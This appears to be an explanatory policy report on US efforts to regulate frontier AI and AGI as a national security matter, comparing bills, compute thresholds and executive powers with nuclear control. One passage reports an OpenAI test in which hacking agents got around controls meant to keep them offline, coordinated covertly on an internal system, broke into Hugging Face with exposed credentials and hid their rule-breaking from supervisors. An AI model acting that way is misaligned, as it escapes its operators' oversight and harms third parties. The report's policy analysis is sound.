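# Whether US Policy Can Treat AGI as a National Security Matter, and How Far the Comparison with Nuclear Proliferation Holds

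## Background on AI policy in Congress and on nuclear control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. US laws and bills define it differently or not at all. During 2026, members of both parties in Congress began describing advanced AI as a national security matter, and many compare it with nuclear weapons. Some draw on civilian nuclear history instead. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called in September for a federal AI agency similar to those for nuclear energy and airplanes.

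If AI resembles nuclear weapons, it seems obvious that defense and intelligence bodies should control it with licenses, secrecy, inspections and treaties.

### Frontier models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few companies that build them. These models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and harmful applications. For example, the same model can help a hospital write software and help a criminal break into that software. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a long task by itself.

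Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations or in chips. Training means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's output improves, and training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips. Because chips are physical objects and few companies make the best ones, a government might be able to count them and control where they go.

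Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights. They fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Running the copy still takes compute, though far less than training did. Some developers publish their weights, often through Hugging Face, a website for storing and sharing models and code.

### How Washington makes AI policy

After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject (in the House, sometimes to several). The choice of committee depends a good deal on how the sponsors wrote the text. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two House bills that would give similar powers to departments overseen by different committees. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of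 Commerce suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. AI also affects jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility is spread across committees that seldom act together, as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* noted.

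The committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and a markup, the session where members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills never reach markup.

The House can pass a bill on the floor with a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can block most legislation by refusing to end debate (the filibuster), and overcoming this takes 60 of the 100 senators. Bills with support in both parties can reach that number. Crowell & Moring reports that in November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting and the costs that data centers impose on electricity customers. Senators can also pass a bill by unanimous consent, but then a single objection stops it. Budget reconciliation needs only a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that it applies to certain changes in spending, revenue and the debt limit,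 so it is poorly suited to a rule requiring AI companies to test their models.

Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Presidents can also act without Congress by issuing executive orders, which tell federal agencies how to use powers they already hold. The next president can cancel these orders, also without a vote. President Biden issued a wide-ranging order on AI oversight in 2023, and President Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office in 2025. The Trump administration introduced its own security review for advanced models in August 2026, but companies take part voluntarily, and industry observers doubted it would have much effect.

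Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, every year for more than six decades. Because it reliably becomes law, members attach measures that would fail on their own, and a president who dislikes one of them has to veto the whole bill. In December 2020, Trump vetoed the NDAA that included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up federal coordination of AI research. His reasons were unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto.

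The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 is still unfinished in early December 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, mainly because the parties disagree over total defense spending and Iran. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties still want to use the bill to limit AI chip sales to China, and that both parties' House leaders support the idea. The armed services committees write the bill, so an AI measure is easier to include if its sponsors can present it as a defense measure. This gives them a practical reason to use the language of security, whether or not it describes the risk well.

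### The origin of nuclear control

The United States built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, in a program run by the Army. After the war, Congress had to decide who would run the program. Scientists campaigned against an early bill that would have left the military a large role, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The act made the government the sole owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and placed information about making weapons under special secrecy rules. Congress also created a joint committee with authority over all atomic energy matters.

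The secrecy extended to allies and ended the wartime cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949. By then, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority had failed at the United Nations, where the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on its terms.

President Eisenhower changed course in 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. A new act in 1954 let private companies in the United States operate reactors under license. Eisenhower's offer led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and applies safeguards, the inspections and material accounting that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material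 to weapons.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required most of its members to do without nuclear weapons, an obligation that neither the act nor the agency had imposed. The treaty is a bargain meant to stop proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but could not help others get them. Every other member gave up the right to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return, these members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, those that had the technology promised to help them, and all members agreed to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

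Nearly every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. It is hard to say how much of the difference the treaty explains, since American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons program also held states back. States without nuclear weapons complain that the armed members have not kept their promise on disarmament.

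### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

Congress had studied AI for years without passing rules for frontier models. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators, with technology executives prominent among the guests. His bipartisan working group reported in 2024 and recommended at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data still failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the closed forums, arguing that they left the public with little idea of why anyone should act.

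In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards but set up controls to keep them off the internet, which the agents got around. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, as summarized in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), hundreds of agents took part. The agents turned an internal software system into a message board and coordinated there without human direction. Once online, they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, and between July 11 and 13 they ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

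OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on July 21. It stressed that the test conditions did not match its normal products, that an internal research model had carried out most of the break-in, and that its customers' data were safe. Those points limit what the break-in can show about AI already on sale. They are less reassuring about loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intent in ways they cannot reliably stop. Operators must notice an attack before they can stop it, and the first detection that OpenAI reports came eight days after this one began.

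The public alarm came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving systems. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Trump and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that hasty regulation would let China win the race. Some of the president's allies suspected that a political campaign was behind Coxon's departure, though he said the decision was his own. Regardless of anyone's motives, the break-in at Hugging Face had happened, and senators from both parties demanded answers from OpenAI about it.

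On September 10, Gold reported that senators of both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). According to Reuters, they were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said the two sides did not yet agree on the bill.

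### What the November elections changed

On November 3 Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. AI played a part, though how large is uncertain. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question didn't separate the two. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, so some of that 56 percent may have been thinking more about electricity bills than about AGI.

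The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats will then chair the committees, set the hearings and issue the subpoenas, but they will not be able to legislate alone. In the Senate they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto when every senator votes. In the House, an override takes 290 votes with full attendance. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in an interview after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," though he added that he was open to good ideas.

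According to a post-election analysis in the National Law Review, oversight will come first, and comprehensive law may not pass before the 2028 election. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The same analysis gives the best odds to bipartisan measures, such as those on children's online safety and chip export controls. Bipartisan support can easily weaken, however, as it has for the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the bill to require more of developers and preserve stricter state laws, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, has not endorsed the changes.

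Democrats have not settled who should handle AI in Congress either. Several want a special committee, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on December 1, has not taken a side.

A security argument is attractive in these conditions because it can win Republican votes and a place in the defense bill, but it may not be sound. Three questions remain open: whether the law and the evidence support treating AGI as a US national security matter, whether the comparison with nuclear proliferation holds for a technology made of chips and copyable files, and which agency or committee ends up responsible for the risk.

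## How US bills and laws define AGI and superintelligence

A law that treats AGI as a security matter has to identify the systems it covers. Since mid-2025, members of Congress have tried four kinds of test: how a system compares with people, how much compute went into training it, how large its developer is, and which dangerous things the system can do. A developer can apply some of these tests before training starts and others only once the model exists, which limits how a regulator could use them.

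### Comparison with human ability

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior defense officials. The bill defines AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

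Much of that wording is open to dispute. "Human intelligence" could mean the intelligence of a typical adult or of the best specialist in each field. "Most cognitive tasks" requires a list of tasks, and a model that can do 60 percent of the tasks on one list may do 40 percent of those on another. "Potential" is even vaguer, because it may include a model that cannot yet do the tasks but could with better tools or further training.

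Congress enacted much of the proposal in December 2025 but left out its definition of AGI. The new law (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025) mentions artificial general intelligence four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that an earlier version of the defense bill had defined AGI in the same words as Rounds. The law also gave the committee a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its duties include writing policy for Defense Department use of systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that "approach or achieve" AGI.

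Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose a different word in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make federal testing compulsory for advanced systems. They define "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
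- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The middle condition is almost the same as Rounds's test for AGI. A system that only equals people can satisfy it, although superintelligence usually means AI well beyond that level. The two definitions differ on autonomy and self-modification. The Energy Department would use the senators' term when advising Congress on whether superintelligence is likely and what to do about it, but the senators attach no duty to the term.

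Sanders and Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence, and they changed their definition of it within three weeks. On September 3, 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applied the term to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". Their September 23 release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The later wording is narrower because matching human performance is no longer enough and "most" is a higher bar than "a broad range". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it compares with people.

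President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A statute's own definition would still apply, but an agency following the president's instruction would use the word for all AI while enforcing a ban on only a small part of it.

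Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, announced an "AGI Safety Act" at a committee hearing on June 25, 2025. The LessWrong post *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress* quotes him as saying it would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with laws that apply to humans. He had not introduced the bill at that point, and his announcement did not define AGI.

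Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on exams, programming work and research problems and compare its results with people's. The results are useful evidence, but none of these definitions specifies which tests to use, which people to compare the model with, or what score qualifies. Scores also depend on the tools and time that evaluators allow. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same model is AGI, and neither could determine before training whether it would be.

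### Training compute

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill instead uses training computation to decide which systems must be tested. It defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part in the bill's testing program.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill has the same threshold but also requires the model to be a "foundation model", meaning that its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The bill's 22 definitions include neither AGI nor superintelligence.

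Compute is the easiest of these quantities to know in advance. Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. The cluster then performs 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The developer can calculate this before the run starts, and a regulator who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can check it.

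The parties would still have to agree on what to count. Developers often continue training a finished model, either on narrower data (fine-tuning) or by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). The FRONTIER Act expressly includes the compute used for this later training in the total. Hawley and Blumenthal refer only to the compute used to train the system, so it is unclear whether later training counts.

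A more serious weakness is that better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Both bills provide awkward ways to revise the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would review the number at least every two years, considering advances in algorithmic efficiency. The official could only raise it, even though those advances are a reason to lower it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the energy secretary propose any new definition, including one that doesn't use compute, but Congress would have to enact a joint resolution approving it, which the president could veto.

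### Developer size

The FRONTIER Act also sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

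According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best*, the bill would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model. Large developers would also need an outside audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Only very large developers would have a licensed organization judge whether their safety practices are good enough. The bill's supporters argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to heavy investment spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

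Accountants can establish a company's tier long before it releases a model, but the tier reflects what the company can afford and is a poor guide to what its model can do. Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would not count as large unless an affiliate had the revenue. It would owe the basic reports but no audit. A laboratory working toward superintelligence without selling products along the way could be in this position.

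### Dangerous capabilities

A definition can also start from the harm. In the FRONTIER Act, "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of these:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear (CBRN) or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
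- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

These categories define the risks for developers to manage. They do not extend the bill to more models, because it covers only risks from models above the compute threshold.

Sanders and Casar's bill gives capabilities a larger role, but accounts differ on how. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring says the definition of superintelligence itself includes the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep operating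 when someone tries to shut the system down. On either account, the bill covers much more than systems that exceed human intelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would also pause development of "advanced AI" until a new department has issued safety rules. The sponsors' one-page summary does not define "advanced AI".

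A capability test can easily be drafted too broadly. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" lists seven alternatives, one of which is a system behaving contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in English after a user has asked for French. Their definition of "scheming", deceiving designers or operators, is narrower. It fits the Hugging Face break-in well. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

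It is less clear whether the same conduct would be reportable under the FRONTIER Act. The bill requires developers to report a model's deception of them only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and lawyers could argue over whether it was also designed to elicit the deception. "Loss of control" is a separate ground for reporting, but the bill does not define it.

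Testers can look for many of these capabilities before release, for example by asking a model to break into a protected network built for the test. If the model succeeds, it has the capability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. No one can test directly whether a system could overthrow a government, so testers would have to infer that from smaller abilities.

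All of this happens after training, which is a problem for a bill that prohibits development as well as deployment. A company might not discover that it had built a banned system until it tested the finished product. Sanders and Casar's bill would partly address this by requiring companies to submit plans before development starts. Its new department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

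### Three cases

Three models illustrate how much the choice of test matters. The first is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, which the company rated Critical for cyber capability, the top level in its own risk framework. The other two are hypothetical. One is a general model with published weights, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold in both compute-based bills. The other is a small model that a university group trained on genetic sequences and that can help redesign a virus.

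| Law or bill | GPT-6 Astra | Open-weight model, 9 × 10^25 operations | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 (military study) | Unclear: no task list or human baseline | Unclear, for the same reason | No: narrow system |
| NDAA Section 1535 (military study, enacted) | Yes, as a current frontier model | Probably, as a current model | Unclear: "advanced" has no definition |
| Risk Evaluation Act, testing duty | Very likely, by compute | No, though later training might count | No |
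| Risk Evaluation Act, "superintelligence" | Unclear: needs all three characteristics | Unclear | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Very likely, in the top tier | No, until later training adds more than 10^25 | No: too small and too specialized |
| Superintelligence ban | Likely by cyber capability, unclear by human comparison | Unclear: depends on capabilities | Unclear: may count as weapons help |

Astra is easiest to classify under the compute-based bills. OpenAI almost certainly used more than 10^26 operations on a flagship model in 2026, and the company is big enough for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra would have no automatic effect under that act, because the commerce secretary would still have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending the model. Under the ban, the rating could be decisive. If unauthorized entry into secured systems is one of the ban's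 criteria, as Crowell & Moring reports, the rating is strong evidence that Astra meets it, and no one would need to settle whether Astra is smarter than people. Such a rule would also give companies a reason to rate their own models lower.

The open-weight model starts outside both compute-based bills, but fine-tuning could bring it under the FRONTIER Act, which counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. If a start-up downloads the model and uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The start-up then appears to have made a frontier model, although it supplied less than a fifth of the compute. It would have to file the basic reports, despite the sponsors' wish to spare small companies. If the start-up never announces the work, a regulator would have trouble finding out, since anyone can download the weights and train them further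 on rented chips.

Most of the bills do not cover the biology model, although their sponsors cite biological weapons among the dangers. The FRONTIER Act would cover it only indirectly, if a frontier model used it as a tool and contributed materially to the harm. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Of these current proposals, only the ban might cover the biology model directly. Casar said the ban would immediately halt AI capable of developing biochemical weapons, and the sponsors' release mentions AI that creates never-before-seen viruses. It is unclear whether the ban applies to small research models or only to advanced general systems.

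### Whether AGI works as a legal category

AGI does not work as a basis for duties on companies. Of the texts compared here, only the two that set up a military study committee use the term. Sponsors who want to impose duties on companies use compute, revenue or a list of dangerous abilities instead. Even Sanders and Casar, who began with a comparison to human ability, added capabilities that an evaluator can look for. The newer Democratic proposals that Crowell & Moring describes also name a specific capability. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, along with superintelligence. Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place.

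In practice, Congress is debating how to regulate frontier models and certain capabilities, whatever its members call the subject. An "AGI bill" may cover Astra but not a virus-design tool.

There is still a good case for leaving AGI undefined in Section 1535. The committee's job is to think ahead, and a fixed definition could mislead it. Under Rounds's wording, officials might have spent their meetings arguing over whether a model qualified as AGI, or set aside a narrow system because it plainly didn't. The enacted text refers to systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, so whenever a company releases a stronger model, the committee has to consider systems beyond it. If officials misjudge what AGI means, their report, due on January 31, 2027, will be poor, but no company or researcher will have broken a law as a result.

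That defense depends on the word mattering little in Section 1535. A drawback is that officials with no definition can put off saying how close AGI is. A prohibition needs much more precise language, because courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban propose prison terms of up to 20 years, but an engineer could not tell from the phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" whether starting a training run would be a crime.

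## What makes AGI a national security matter in US law

The government can use most of its security powers on AGI without a legal definition of the term, because those powers depend on an official finding that national security is at stake. US law has no single definition of "national security" either. The statute on classified evidence in criminal trials defines it as "the national defense and foreign relations of the United States", but many other laws leave it undefined.

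People who call AGI a national security matter could mean any of four things:

- Security agencies study it.
- Official policy names it as a threat to the country.
- It gives the government grounds to use special legal powers.
- Congress or the president has put the whole field under security agencies.

A subject can meet one of these descriptions without the others. The Pentagon spent years studying climate change, for example, but did not gain authority to license power stations.

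### Study, threat and control

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 gives senior Pentagon officials a legal duty to study AGI and plan for it through a steering committee. It is unclear how seriously they take this duty. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, but three months later no public document showed whether it had.

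The committee must also assess how adversaries are pursuing AGI and what threats could follow. That comes close to naming AGI as a threat, but Congress asked for an assessment and made no finding of its own. Executive policy in 2026 mostly treats advanced AI as something to acquire. Kraus quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models do not reliably do what people intend. In June, a presidential memorandum gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models.

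Congress has usually identified particular suppliers as the danger. For example, the most recent defense act bars the Pentagon from using models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. None of this is an official finding that AGI itself threatens the country.

The US government has not put AI under its security agencies. Private companies build frontier models without a federal license, and two civilian departments, Commerce and the Treasury, run most of the existing controls. It is harder to say whether AGI gives the government grounds to use special powers.

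### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offer a theory of how a subject moves from ordinary debate to special powers, a process they call securitization. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or something else of great value, and claims that the threat justifies measures outside the normal rules, such as secrecy or limits on rights. Anyone can make this "securitizing move", but it succeeds only if an audience accepts it.

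Securitization theory is not a test of whether a threat is real. People can dismiss a real danger or pass emergency laws against an imaginary one. Buzan and his colleagues generally saw securitization as a failure of normal politics, which allows more time for argument.

Members of Congress who compare AI with nuclear weapons are making a securitizing move, and so far Congress as a whole has not accepted it. But Congress agreed to many extraordinary measures decades ago, when it gave presidents standing powers to use after declaring an emergency or finding a risk. A president who uses one of these powers for AI does not have to persuade Congress again. The courts are then the main audience that can still refuse, and their decision depends on what each statute allows.

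### The powers the executive already holds

In a memo written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, the legal research institute LawAI surveyed these statutes to see whether the government could use them to track and license AI hardware and the training and release of frontier models. LawAI concluded that the statutes were not enough for this, although several of the powers they grant could cover part of it.

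**Export controls.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 aims to restrict exports of items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of other countries in ways that harm US security. It also requires the executive branch to identify emerging technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". The Commerce Department keeps the list of controlled items and issues the licenses, so far mainly for chips.

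US export controls cover software and data, and LawAI notes that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If Commerce added the weights of a frontier model to its control list, the developer might need licenses for some of its own foreign engineers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

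Export controls do not apply to training a model in Texas and selling access to Americans, because neither is an export. Commerce's regulations also generally exempt software published without restrictions. A developer can therefore avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights for anyone to use, although preventing such unrestricted access would be the main goal of a nonproliferation policy.

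**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. After declaring a national emergency over the threat, the president can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. These dealings could include a foreign investment in an AI company or the company's sale of computing time to a Chinese laboratory. Biden used the act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and Congress gave that program its own statute in December 2025.

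The act is poorly suited to restricting an American company that builds AGI at home with American money. An administration could argue that foreign spies might steal the model, but it would then have to justify restricting the company they would be stealing from. The act also protects the exchange of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

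The **Defense Production Act** applies directly to American companies. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and has since widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. LawAI says an administration could in theory reserve scarce chips for developers that meet its safety conditions, or order developers that don't meet them to put other work first.

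LawAI considers this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the Defense Production Act's separate power to prioritize orders, but they did so to get more masks and ventilators made. Using the act to hold an industry back would be new.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pace for larger training runs, similar to what Amodei urged in September 2026. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". These powers depend on Congress continuing to renew the act, whose 2019 extension ran only to September 2025.

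The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the patent office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency concludes that publishing the patent application would be "detrimental to the national security". The order lasts up to a year, is renewable, and carries a possible prison sentence for violations. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. The government could use such an order to stop a company from publishing a new training method, but only if the company had applied for a patent instead of keeping the method a trade secret.

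Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk" without following the usual procedure for barring contractors. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers sensitive Pentagon systems and defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Civilian agencies can also use the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that its definition is wider, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. This difference in wording helped decide two court cases in 2026.

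### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden based his main rule for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, apparently on Section 705. His executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical test, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for biological models.

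Companies had to report on how they trained their models and secured that training, who held the model weights and how the companies protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. By late January 2024, according to LawAI, Commerce was requiring reports, though it had published no details. It proposed a quarterly reporting system in September 2024 but never completed it.

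Republican officials and some industry groups argued that the act is about increasing production and that AI was not a national emergency. In its memo, LawAI calls these arguments legally dubious but accepts that the rule was unusual. Officials had mostly used Section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, but this rule had no end date. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had warned that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on the owners and employees of American businesses.

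Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on the question. The executive branch had treated large training runs as a security matter for less than 15 months, without a new law.

### The argument that no new law is needed

These powers suggest a short argument:

1. Existing security powers are broad enough to cover the development of AGI.
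2. Courts defer to the executive on national security.
3. Therefore the executive can treat AGI as a security matter without a new law.

US law only partly allows the government to treat AGI as a national security matter. The government can restrict an AI company's exports, foreign investment in it and its sales to federal agencies, and can require it to provide information. It has much less power over whether the company trains a model. Only the allocation power in the Defense Production Act comes close to covering that decision, and a court would have to accept a use of it that no president has tried.

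The second premise has better support. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said courts are traditionally reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Deference is also weaker when a president has no statute to rely on. In 1952, the Court made President Truman give back the country's steel mills, which he had seized to keep production going during the Korean War.

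### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting that a statute gives the executive power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. A system for licensing AI training would run into the same problem if it relied on the Defense Production Act, because an administration would be claiming a new power under a 1950 law to control one of the country's largest industries.

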